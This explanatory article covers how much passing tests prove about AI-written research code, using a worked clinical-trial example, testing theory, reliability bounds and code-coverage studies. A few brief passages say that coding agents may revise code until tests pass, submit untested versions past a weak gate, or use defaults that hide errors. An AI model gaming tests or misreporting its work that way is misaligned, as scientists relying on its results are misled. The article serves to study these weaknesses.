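# What passing tests show about research and analysis code written by AI

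## Research code, test suites and a worked example

Research code is code whose output serves as evidence for a scientific claim. It includes simulations, statistical analyses and the data pipelines that clean and combine raw data before analysis. Scientists write much of this code themselves, but they now give a growing share of the work to coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and revise code over many steps. An agent can return several hundred lines that nobody reads closely, and people often accept them because they pass a set of automated tests. Passing is evidence, but its strength depends on what the tests contain and on things that no test of the code can check.

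### A small clinical trial

In this example, a trial has 200 participants, 100 in a treated arm and 100 in a control arm. One table holds each participant's id, arm and clinic. Another holds the id and week 12 score, with −9 recorded for missing scores.

The analysis program replaces every −9 with a proper missing value. It joins the two tables on id with an inner join, which keeps only the ids that appear in both. It then reports the difference between the mean treated score and the mean control score, together with the standard error of that difference, and it counts only non-missing values. In Python the program and its only test might look like this:

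```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd

def analyse(people, scores):
    scores = scores.assign(score=scores["score"].replace(-9, np.nan))
    data = people.merge(scores, on="id", how="inner")
    t = data.loc[data["arm"] == "treated", "score"]
    c = data.loc[data["arm"] == "control", "score"]
    diff = t.mean() - c.mean()
    se = np.sqrt(t.var() / t.count() + c.var() / c.count())
    return diff, se

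def test_difference():
    people = pd.DataFrame({"id": [1, 2, 3, 4],
                           "arm": ["treated", "treated", "control", "control"],
                           "clinic": ["A", "A", "B", "B"]})
    scores = pd.DataFrame({"id": [1, 2, 3, 4], "score": [12, 14, 10, 12]})
    diff, se = analyse(people, scores)
    assert diff == 2.0
```

In the real data, the 97 treated participants with a score average 13 and the 99 control participants with a score average 11, so the correct difference is 2.0. Its standard error is √(s₁²/97 + s₂²/99), where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the observed scores in the treated and control arms. The divisors are 97 and 99 rather than 100 because three treated participants and one control have no score.

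The test uses four invented participants instead. The treated scores are 12 and 14, which average 13, and the control scores are 10 and 12, which average 11. The program returns the difference, 2.0, and the test passes.

### Tests, assertions and oracles

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides every test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. An oracle can be a known answer or a trusted second program. In the trial test, the input is the pair of four-row tables and the oracle is the number 2.0, which a person can work out by hand. The last line of the test is an assertion, a condition that must hold or the test fails. An assertion need not contain the exact answer; it could require only that the standard error be positive, which would be a much weaker check. A test suite is a set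 of tests that a computer runs automatically, typically after each change to the program.

The oracle is usually the hard part of a test to supply. Somebody has to know the right output from a source other than the program, and for many programs nobody does, or finding out takes as much work as writing the program did. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. A test with four participants and whole-number scores avoids it altogether, which is one reason people write tests that small.

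### What a coding agent does

These systems are usually coding agents, which *SCATE* (2026) defines as programs that run in a terminal, driven by a language model, and that search, edit, build and test a software project over many rounds, adjusting to compiler messages and test results. Its examples include Codex CLI and Claude Code. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, describes these rounds more precisely. When the agent lacks a fact, it writes a probe, a short piece of code that it runs once to find out. It reads the output, writes what it learned into code that stays in the project, runs that code and its tests, and revises when something fails. An agent with the trial task would probably print a few rows of the score table, notice a −9 among scores that are otherwise around 12, add the line that recodes it, and run the test. In a corpus of 29,260 agent logs, Monperrus found that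 about one line of code in four belonged to a probe.

The amount of testing inside this loop varies a great deal. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs in which six models tried to repair 500 real faults in open-source Python projects and were left free to test or not. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one test file on 83.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 on 2.4%, yet they solved nearly the same share, 74.4% and 71.8%. The test files contained more statements that print a value than assertions. A print statement has no oracle, so nothing fails when the value is wrong, and the agent has to judge the output itself. When the researchers told four of the models to write more test files, or fewer, the number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500. These results show that "the agent tested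 its code" can mean very different things, but they come from ordinary software repairs by models of late 2025 and are weak evidence about statistical work.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI-written code for finite element analysis (a method for computing how structures deform), describes a submission gate that checks only whether the latest run ended without an error. This does not guarantee that the agent submits the same version of the code that the tests ran on.

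### Why tests make attractive judges

A test suite takes very few resources to run, needs no human reader and gives the same kind of result for the thousandth program as for the first. These properties matter most in training, where reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward. One common method trains a separate reward model on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, as *Agent-RLVR* (2025) explains, a grader or a set of unit tests (tests of one small piece of a program) replaces the reward model. The code can be very short. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) copies the candidate program and its tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that practitioners widely regard this pass/fail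 signal as the most reliable reward available for software repair tasks.

All of this assumes that checking a program is easier than writing one. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, and argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Code is not inherently easy to verify, because reading someone else's program for mistakes is tedious. A good test suite makes it easier, because a person does the hard thinking once, when choosing inputs and working out expected answers, and every later check takes little effort.

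The saving therefore depends on that earlier work, and the essay notes that some data-processing code takes as long to verify as to write. The trial program is an example, because confirming that 2.0 is right for the 200 real participants means recoding, joining and averaging the real tables by some other route, which amounts to repeating the analysis. The Qwen Team argue that for coding agents the classical asymmetry is reversing, since agents now generate complex solutions easily while reliable checking remains hard. They argue that every verifier is a stand-in for what the person wanted, and that unit tests capture only a small part of it. They have large software projects with loosely worded requests in mind, but scientists face a similar problem, and OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) names validation as the new bottleneck.

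### How research code differs from a web service

Much of software testing developed around products that many people use every day. If a web shop charges the wrong price, a customer complains. But an analysis script may run on one dataset, produce one table for one article, and never run again. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) points out that this changes what counts as success. Ordinary software needs only one of several attempts to pass the tests, whereas a finding should be judged by whether another run of the same request would have led to a different conclusion.

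Cui and Alexander collected 480 attempts by six models at one task: combining twelve years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, identifying reappointments and fitting a regression. The output almost always had the right columns and values in the allowed range, so a check on its form would have accepted nearly all the attempts. But the estimated slopes differed in size and even in sign, largely because the programs sorted records, treated missing values or excluded records differently. Most attempts found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, but a few found one. Cui and Alexander note that an estimate that differs from the human one is not necessarily wrong. The study also covered only one task, and the models could not look at their output and try again, as an agent can.

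The correct output of research code is often unknown beforehand, since the code is written to find it. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviewed 62 studies, all from before 2013, and found this problem along with several others that make it worse. All of them predate AI-written code. Requirements are vague at the start because the work is exploratory. Rounding errors and simplifications in the model can mask a fault. Scientists tend to test the code only on the problem they first wrote it for, and often to assess their scientific model rather than to find mistakes in the code.

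Code can also run without error and return a wrong number that looks plausible. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the task of estimating a causal effect from synthetic data with a known reference estimate of 1.428. All nine produced code that ran, but models from two different companies returned the same wrong value, 5.075, which a reader could not identify as wrong without the reference. In a larger set of 426 AI-written analyses that ran without error, 66 (15.5%) failed verification. In 26 of these the researchers could not extract an estimate, which a reader might well notice, leaving 40 clearly silent errors, or 9.4% of the analyses. But the tolerance was generous, counting any estimate within 50% of the reference as correct. At a tolerance of 10%, the failure rate rises to 27.2%.

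An analysis should stop as soon as the data are not as expected, even though a web server should keep running after bad input. The essay *Writing scientific code using agents* observes that agents tend to write code that keeps running, with default values that hide errors, because that is good practice in most settings. In the trial, suppose someone typed "treatd" for one participant. A program that assigns everyone not labelled "treated" to the control group will finish normally, with that participant in the wrong group.

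Any test suite is an improvement on common practice. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) collected 527 written accounts from researchers in 2025, each about one occasion when they used AI for programming. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code to see whether it was acceptable. Automated tests appear in 3% and review by another person in 2%. The study coded only what people chose to mention, so the true shares may be higher, though they are unlikely to be high.

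### Three gaps between a program and a research question

A reported result depends on a research question, an analysis intended to answer it, a specification of what the program must do, and the code. Mistakes can enter between any two consecutive steps, and different checks catch mistakes at different points.

Unit tests check whether code follows its specification. If the specification requires −9 to be treated as missing and the program averages the −9s in with the other scores, the program doesn't follow the specification. The assertion that four given participants yield 2.0 follows from the specification, so a program that returns anything else violates it.

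The specification can depart from the intended analysis. If the trial's statistician knows that −9 means missing but never writes it down, a program that averages the −9s does what the specification requires, and a test derived from the same document will pass. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which examines such omissions in research ideas, counts a specification as ready for coding only if a competent person could build a faithful first version without unsupported assumptions about the core method. Where something is missing, a plausible implementation hides the open choice instead of settling it. The New Brunswick results above show the numerical effect of such omissions. The instructions didn't specify how to handle sorting and missing values, as a manager's instructions to a junior analyst wouldn't, and each program handled them in its own way without reporting the choice.

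The intended analysis can also fail to answer the research question. The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. A complete, unambiguous plan can still target the wrong estimand, or target the right one but misstate the uncertainty of the estimate. If the trial had assigned whole clinics rather than individual people to each arm, the standard error formula in the program above would be wrong, even if the code computed it correctly.

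Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that these gaps are separate. In 23 tasks modelled on published papers, nine models first committed to a design and then wrote code for it. Their programs recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each model's design with a reference design, the share rose to 51.5%, but the other 48.5% still failed despite having the right design. The reference also fixed practical conventions such as units and the form of the standard error, so better design does not explain the whole gain.

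## What a passing result proves, in logic and in probability

When a program passes a test, its output was acceptable for that test's input. People who rely on the pass usually want to conclude that the program is also right on inputs nobody tested. That follows logically only under strict conditions. Passing tests can also be used to calculate a limit on how often the program fails, which is a weaker conclusion, but the usual calculation rests on assumptions that research code rarely meets.

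### Dijkstra's remark

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra describes a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There were 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Someone who looks only at the circuit's inputs and outputs can therefore check only a negligible fraction of the pairs, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concludes that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

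The trial program has far more possible inputs than the circuit. If each of 200 participants has a score that is either −9 or a whole number from 0 to 20, there are 22²⁰⁰ possible score tables, a number with 269 digits.

Dijkstra's remark has limits, though. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that tests do show the absence of bugs for the inputs tested, and that a person can test a function with few possible inputs on all of them. Dijkstra thought people could establish correctness by reasoning from the program's structure, which covers many inputs at once.

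He wanted a multiplier to be right on every pair because nobody knows in advance which few pairs it will have to multiply. A scientist with a finished dataset already knows which input the program has to handle. Comparing the program's output on the 200 real participants with the right answer would settle whether the reported result is correct, whatever the program does with other tables. Because of the oracle problem, the scientist doesn't have that answer, and so has to test the program on other inputs and generalise from them.

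### When a finite test would be a proof

Goodenough and Gerhart worked out what such a generalisation requires in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). They considered test criteria, which are rules for what counts as an adequate set of test inputs. "Any table of four participants with no missing scores" is a criterion, and many different test sets satisfy it. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, writes their two conditions as formulas, which in words are:

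- A criterion is reliable for a program if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that the program passes every one of them or fails every one.
- A criterion is valid for a program if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion makes it fail.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, and the program passes one test set that satisfies the criterion, then the program is correct on every input. Suppose the program were wrong on some input. Because the criterion is valid, the program would fail some test set that satisfies it. Because the criterion is reliable, the program would then fail every such test set, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

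Without the line that recodes −9, the trial program still passes every test set of complete tables, so a criterion that requires complete tables is reliable for this program but not valid. If the criterion allows any tables, with or without −9s, some test sets expose the fault and others don't, so it is valid but not reliable. A criterion that requires a −9 among the treated scores and none among the controls is both, because averaging in the −9 always lowers the treated mean. But this third criterion is not valid for a program that recodes −9 in the treated arm and not in the control arm, because that program passes every test set of this kind.

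Both properties therefore depend on the program under test. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, cite an objection by Weyuker and Ostrand that, for any given program, every criterion has at least one of the two properties. If no test set satisfying the criterion makes the program fail, the criterion is reliable, and if some test set does, it is valid. Knowing that a criterion has both properties requires knowledge of the program's faults, which the tester lacks. Bougé describes the whole procedure as a proof in two parts. Somebody first proves that the criterion is reliable and valid, and a computer then runs the tests, so a passing suite supplies only the second part.

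### Howden's result

Howden proved in 1976 that no algorithm can do the first part automatically for every program. In *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982) report the result as showing that no algorithm exists for finding criteria with the required properties.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. An algorithm that could produce, for any program, a finite test set whose success guarantees correctness would solve this problem, so no such algorithm exists. To see why, take any program Q and write a second program that accepts a number n, runs Q for n steps, and returns 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. If the specification requires 0 for every n, the second program is correct exactly when Q never stops.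 Running the second program on its test set would therefore reveal whether Q ever stops.

Every program has a suitable finite test set. If the program is wrong, one input on which it fails is enough, and if it is correct, any input will do. Howden's theorem rules out only a general method for finding such a set without already knowing whether the program is correct.

The theorem also doesn't cover programs about which the tester knows something beforehand. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite set of tests suffices if the program and a correct version both belong to a known finite list of candidates. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the list's length, so squaring the length only doubles that limit. Chow avoids the general problem in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* by testing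 only control logic that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can represent.

*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) considers LISP programs that only take lists apart and rearrange the pieces, with no loops, conditions or unnecessary steps. If two such programs agree on a single input whose elements are all different, they agree on every input for which both are defined. Each output element shows which input position it came from, so one example reveals the entire rearrangement.

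In all these cases, a few passes amount to a proof only when combined with knowledge from outside the tests. Bougé makes the general point that a conclusion about all inputs needs a prior hypothesis, for instance that the program handles every input of a certain kind correctly if it handles one correctly. A person who has read the trial program may reasonably assume this about tables with no missing scores, but someone who accepted an agent's code without reading it has no basis for the assumption.

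### A bound on the failure rate

Statistics offers a conclusion that needs no knowledge of the code. Let p be the program's failure rate, the probability that it gives a wrong output on an input drawn at random. The program passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long run of passes becomes. That probability falls to 5% when

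(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n passes and no failures, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This means that if the true rate were at or above that bound, n passes in a row would occur at most 5% of the time, not that the program has a 95% chance of being correct.

For 20 tests the bound is about 14%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 tests, and below 0.01% takes almost 30,000. When the number of tests, n, is more than a few dozen, the bound is close to 3/n. Even if the trial program's one test had been a random draw, the bound would be 95%.

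Engineers use this kind of reasoning for safety-critical software that must act on demand. In an example from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), where the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands, the software must handle between 46,861 and 51,882 demands without a failure, depending on what the assessor assumes about it beforehand. Few research programs have even the 299 tests that a 1% bound requires, and their tests seldom satisfy the premises of the calculation.

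The bound on the failure rate holds only for inputs that come from the same source as the test inputs. Zhu and colleagues call random testing representative when its inputs follow the distribution that the program will meet in operation. People who write research code usually invent small, tidy test inputs. Without its recoding line, the trial program passes any number of tests on tables with no missing values. On the real data, it treats three −9s in the treated arm and one in the control arm as real values, and reports a difference of 1.54 instead of 2.0.

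Drawing the test inputs from the real data does not fully solve this, because a small sample can miss rare values that the full dataset contains. Suppose a tester builds each test table from two treated and two control participants, chosen at random from the 200. Only four of the 200 lack a score, so about 92% of these tables contain no −9. The faulty program has roughly one chance in five of passing 20 such tests, although it is certain to be wrong on the full dataset.

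**Independent tests.** Twenty tests count as twenty independent tests only if, once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one gives no information about the others. Programmers often write one small table and derive many tests from it, and a coding agent can produce dozens of near-copies in a minute. If 20 tests fall into four groups whose members always pass or fail together, they count as only four independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 14% to 53%.

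Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined this premise for a safety system in a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass extensive testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes one way this can happen. A faulty test generator may never produce the inputs on which the program fails, so passing more of its tests would add no evidence that the program is reliable.

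A related problem arises when an agent repairs its code between test runs, because a report of "20 passed" covers only the last run. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* cites a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright, which showed that restarting the count after each repair is less conservative than keeping the earlier failure in the record and assuming that the repair left the software no more reliable than before.

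**A correct oracle.** In the calculation, p is the rate of wrong outputs, but a test suite detects only the wrong outputs that its oracles reject. If they reject half of them, 20 passes support a bound of about 28% instead of 14%. If they reject none of a certain kind, the passes give no information about that kind. For example, the trial's test checks the difference in means but not the standard error, so a program that divided both variances by 100, instead of by 97 and 99, would pass it on every possible table.

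Adrion and colleagues had a more basic doubt about using random tests for statistical assurance of software. Chip makers already tested chips this way in 1982, and it worked because errors in chips appeared correlated and statistically predictable, but they wrote that errors in software were not.

### A script that runs once

Even if every premise held, many scientists would not need a bound on the failure rate. A failure rate is useful for a program that handles a stream of inputs. If a web shop miscalculates 1% of its orders, its owner can estimate the cost and set money aside for refunds. The same applies to some research code, such as a pipeline that processes new sensor readings every night or a simulation that runs under thousands of different settings.

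The trial analysis runs on one dataset. Its output is either right or wrong, and because the program involves no randomness, running it again gives the same number. A program that fails on only one dataset in a thousand can still be wrong here, if this dataset has the feature that triggers the fault. Another may fail on half of all conceivable datasets, say every one with a duplicated id, and be right here because the trial has no duplicates. The failure rate averages over datasets the scientist will never analyse, but a reader of the article needs the probability that this program gave the right answer on this one.

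### The chance of correctness after a pass

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the probability that a program that passes its tests is correct. It uses two quantities. The first is c, the chance, before anyone runs the tests, that the program is correct, meaning right on the dataset that matters. The second is the miss rate m, the chance that a wrong program passes the test suite. We assume for now that the suite never rejects a correct program.

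Imagine 1,000 programs written for similar tasks, with c = 0.6. Of these, 600 are correct and all pass. The other 400 are wrong, and with m = 0.5 half of them pass too. That makes 800 passing programs, of which 600 are correct, or 75%. With m = 0.1 only 40 wrong programs pass, and 600 of 640 is 94%. In general,

chance of correctness after a pass = c / (c + m(1 − c)).

| Chance of correctness before the tests (c) | After a pass, m = 0.5 | After a pass, m = 0.1 | After a pass, m = 0.01 |
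|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of being correct divided by the chance of being wrong. A pass multiplies the odds by 1/m. If c = 0.6, the odds start at 1.5 to 1. A pass raises them to 3 to 1 if m = 0.5 and to 15 to 1 if m = 0.1. If m = 1, every wrong program passes and the odds do not change.

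Even a competent author can have a c as low as 0.6, because small risks accumulate. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability pᴺ. For twenty steps that are each 97.5% likely to be right, that probability is about 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found a success rate of 0.515 for programs written from a reference design. If c is 0.515, a pass raises it to 0.68 when m is 0.5 and to 0.91 when m is 0.1.

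Suites sometimes reject correct programs, for example because a test allows less rounding error than the computation produces, or checks how the program handles duplicated ids when the real data have none. This makes a pass slightly less informative. If a suite with m = 0.1 rejected a tenth of correct programs, the 94% would fall to 93%. Changing m has a much larger effect.

The number of tests is a poor guide to m, the chance that a wrong program passes. Suppose that half of the wrong programs mishandle −9, and that the other half contain an arithmetic fault that each test independently has an even chance of catching. With one test on a complete table, m is 0.75. With five such tests it is about 0.52, and with 20 it is 0.50. More tests on complete tables would leave it there, because they cannot expose the first fault. Adding one test with a −9 among the treated scores brings m below one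 in a million. If the program had a 0.6 chance of being correct before testing, that chance is 0.75 after it passes the 20 tests and over 0.999 after it passes all 21.

Real wrong programs have more than two kinds of fault, so no single extra test does this much in practice. But the example shows why "20 passed" and "21 passed" can be very different evidence, and why the count alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The miss rate also depends on who wrote the program, because it is an average over the mistakes that author tends to make. It rises when an agent revises its code until the tests pass, because the wrong programs that remain are the ones the suite cannot detect. To estimate m, someone has to run the suite on programs known to be wrong, such as copies of the code with small deliberate changes.

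## Code coverage and the cases it leaves unmeasured

Running a test suite on deliberately wrong programs takes work, so people often use code coverage instead to judge how thorough their tests are. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests execute, and a tool can record it while the tests run. A fault in a line that no test executes cannot make a test fail, so low coverage is a real warning. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are thorough, and for data analysis it can be almost no evidence.

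### Statements, branches, conditions and paths

Suppose that some of the trial's clinics record scores in tenths of a point, and that the code −8 marks a participant who refused to answer. This function cleans one score:

```python
def clean(score, tenths):
    if tenths:
        score = score / 10
    if score == -9 or score == -8:
        score = np.nan
    return score
```

Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run. The body of this function has five such statements. A test that calls it with 120 and `tenths` set to true, and expects 12, runs four of them. Adding a test that calls it with −9 and `tenths` set to false, and expects a missing value, brings statement coverage to 100%.

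Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes in a program that its tests reach. The two `if` statements can each be true or false, giving four outcomes, and the same two tests reach them all. Full statement coverage does not guarantee full branch coverage. A single test with −90 and `tenths` true would run all five statements but reach only two of the four outcomes. *Branch coverage measurement*, a page in the manual for the Python tool Coverage.py, calls a decision with an untaken outcome a partial branch, which the tool flags.

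Condition coverage requires each individual comparison to be true at least once and false at least once during testing. The second `if` contains two comparisons, and neither of the first two tests makes `score == -8` true. If the programmer had typed −88 instead of −8, both tests would still pass with full branch coverage. A third test, with a score of −8, covers the missing case.

Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program that the tests take. Two `if` statements give four routes, and the three tests take two of them. A fourth test, with a score of 12 and `tenths` false, takes another. The last route needs a score that equals −9 or −8 after the division, so the tester must pass in −90 or −80. With that fifth test, the suite reaches 100% on all four measures, and every test passes.

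The function is still wrong. When a clinic that uses tenths enters −9, the function divides first, gets −0.9, does not recognise it and returns it as a real score. The first test had already covered this path with the input 120.

Few programs are small enough for full path coverage. Each independent `if` doubles the number of possible paths, so ten give 1,024 paths and twenty give more than a million. The number of branch outcomes grows much more slowly, to 20 for ten `if`s and 40 for twenty. A loop that applied `clean` to 200 participants would have 4²⁰⁰ possible paths, a number with 121 digits.

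### Running a line and checking its result

A coverage tool records which lines ran, whether or not a test checked the results. A suite with no assertions can therefore reach 100% coverage. *Flaws in coverage measurement* (Batchelder, 2007) describes a sorting function that only reverses its list. The tests give it 4, 2, 5, 3, 1 and check that the result is a list, has five elements and starts with 1. They all pass, with 100% statement coverage, although the function returns 1, 3, 5, 2, 4.

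The trial's four-row test has the same weakness, because it never checks the standard error. If someone replaced the line that computes it with `se = 0`, the test would still pass and coverage would still be 100%. In the test data each arm has two scores with a variance of 2, so the standard error should be √(2/2 + 2/2), or about 1.41. An assertion that checks this value would catch the wrong line without changing the coverage figure.

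The test also runs the line that recodes −9, but its input contains no −9. Batchelder describes Python's text-replacement function as essentially a big `if` statement, hidden in code that the coverage tool does not measure. In his example, a function rewrites addresses that begin with "https://" and gets the replacement wrong. The test uses an address that begins with "http://", so the mistake has no effect. Likewise, if a programmer typed −99 instead of −9 in the trial program, it could still pass the test with full coverage. On the real data, the mistyped program would give the same wrong difference as the program with no recoding line.

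### Few branches, varied data

The trial function has seven statements, no `if` and no loop, so there is only one path through it. Any test that runs to the end gives 100% statement, branch and path coverage, which means a careless test suite can get the same coverage report as a thorough one.

Much analysis code uses vectorised operations from table libraries, which act on a whole column at once and replace loops over rows. The expression `data["arm"] == "treated"` makes 200 comparisons in the real trial, but a coverage tool records one executed line. The decisions happen inside the library, where measuring coverage would help little because most of the branches have nothing to do with the analysis. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) raise this problem for Spark, a system for processing very large datasets, in *Efficient Fuzz Testing for Apache Spark Using Framework Abstraction*. They argue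 that ordinary branch coverage is unlikely to separate the logic of an analysis from the code of the framework that runs it.

When an analysis has explicit branches, its tests can cover all of them without including the values it handles incorrectly. One program in the Spark paper averages income by age group. It puts people older than 20 and younger than 40 in the "20-39" group and people younger than 20 in the youngest group. A final `else` puts everyone left over in the group above 65. Test data with four people aged 10, 30, 50 and 70 covers every branch. But a person aged exactly 20 meets none of the conditions, so the program counts their income with that of the over-65s. The paper's tool found the error by generating a row with that age.

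### Counting data conditions

Analysis code needs a measure of which situations in the data the tests contain. Researchers who generate test data for large table-processing programs have one. Li, Reichenbach and colleagues, in *SEDGE*, adopt definitions by Olston and colleagues that state what each table operation should meet:

- A filter should meet at least one row that passes and one that fails.
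- A join should produce at least one matched row.
- A union should receive rows from both tables.
- A grouping should produce groups of at least two rows.
- An operation that removes duplicates should meet a duplicate.

The completeness of the test data is the share of these situations that occur for each operation, averaged over the operations.

Small random samples often do badly on this measure, especially with joins. If a tester drew four rows at random from each of the trial's two tables, there would be a 92% chance that no id appeared in both samples and the join returned an empty table.

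However, the four-row test scores 100%. Its ids match, and each selection of an arm keeps two rows and drops two. The recoding of −9 counts as a simple transformation, which is covered once it receives any input. These definitions apply to any program, so they don't account for this dataset's special codes.

A scientist can write a more specific list by taking the program line by line, noting which rows or tables each line might handle differently, and then adding the special values in the data's documentation. For the trial the list might look like this:

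| Condition in the data | In the four-row test? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scores in both arms | Yes |
| Two equal scores | Yes |
| A −9 in the treated arm | No |
| A −9 in the control arm | No |
| A participant with no row in the score table | No |
| A score whose id is not in the participant table | No |
| The same id twice in the score table | No |
| Rows in a different order in the two tables | No |
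| Different numbers of scores in the two arms | No |
| An arm label with a different spelling | No |
| An arm with no scores at all | No |
| Scores in a different unit | No |

The test meets two of the twelve conditions. It meets one of these, tied values, only by accident, because 12 occurs in both arms. Ties do not affect a mean, though they would affect an analysis based on ranks. Another person would write a different list of conditions, so "two of twelve" means little without the list.

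The list is useful because the scientist can look for most of these conditions in the real data without knowing the right answer to the analysis. The trial data contain −9s in both arms and different numbers of scores, so at least three of the untested conditions matter for the reported result. If a condition such as a repeated id does not occur in the data, the program can still check for it and stop if it appears.

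Another test, with seven participants, would meet four more conditions. Its treated scores are 12, 14 and −9, its control scores are 9, 11, 13 and −9, and its score table is in reverse order of id. The correct difference is still 2.0, and the standard error is √(2/2 + 4/3), about 1.53. A program that ignored the ids and pasted the tables side by side would pass the four-row test, where both tables list the ids in the same order, but fail this one. Code coverage is 100% with or without the new test.

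Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a measure called combinatorial coverage, which counts the combinations of input settings in a test set, independently of the code. The function `clean` receives three kinds of score (ordinary, −9 and −8) from clinics that use one of two units, which makes six combinations. The five tests that achieved full path coverage include four of them. The two they omit, −9 and −8 from a clinic that uses tenths, are the two on which the function fails. *Input Space Coverage Matters* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2020) argues that measures of this kind are needed alongside code coverage.

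Tests still need assertions even when data conditions are counted, because a test can contain a −9 and never check what the program did with it. A list of data conditions also contains only those its writer thought of. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) makes this point about coding agents, whose own tests exercise the behaviour the agent had in mind. Simulations have their own conditions to list. For example, if every test uses a cube with sides of length 1, a program that confuses length, area and volume will pass.

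### Coverage as a predictor of fault detection

Coverage could still be a good guide if test suites with high coverage tended to find more faults. The usual starting point for this question is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014), a study of large Java programs. Earlier studies had mostly used small programs, and some had ignored the number of tests in each suite. A larger suite usually executes more code and finds more faults, so coverage and the number of faults found could rise together even if coverage itself added nothing.

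Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five open-source systems of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers. From each system's tests they drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, and so on, up to suites of 3,000 tests where the system had enough, for a total of 31,000 suites. They measured each suite's statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition coverage, which requires 2ⁿ tests for a decision with n conditions.

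To measure how well a suite finds faults, they ran it on mutants, copies of the program with one small deliberate change, and counted how many made a test fail. The raw score divides that count by the number of detectable mutants. It tends to rise with coverage because no test can detect a change in a line it doesn't run. The normalised score divides the count by the number of detectable mutants in lines the suite ran, so it comes closer to measuring how well the tests check the code they run.

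They compared the rankings of suites by coverage and by effectiveness using Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs of suites that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.94 means the rankings agree on 97% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half.

When suite size was ignored, τ for the raw score was between 0.79 and 0.95 in all five systems. For the normalised score, it was between 0.50 and 0.84 in four systems and −0.35 in the fifth, a database called HSQLDB. The HSQLDB suites with higher coverage ran a lot of code without detecting many of the changes in it.

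Comparing only suites of the same size lowered every correlation. The correlation with coverage was then generally moderate for the raw score and low for the normalised score, but it varied widely between systems. In Joda Time, a date library, τ fell from 0.80–0.85 to about zero. In Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, τ for the raw score fell from 0.94 to 0.46–0.85, a range Inozemtseva and Holmes thought could still be informative. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the scores no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested code but is a poor target.

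They acknowledged several weaknesses. They treated every mutant that the full suite missed as undetectable, which removed up to 35% of the mutants in one system. Few of their random suites had very high coverage, the level at which the relationship appeared in some earlier studies. All five systems were established Java projects with unusually large test suites, very different from a short analysis script.

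Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) objected to the method itself in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, which Holmes co-wrote. They argue that developers do not build suites by drawing a fixed number of tests at random. Developers write tests for a purpose, such as exercising a new feature, and that purpose determines how many they write. The number of tests is also a poor measure of a suite's size, since a programmer can merge ten tests into one without changing what they check.

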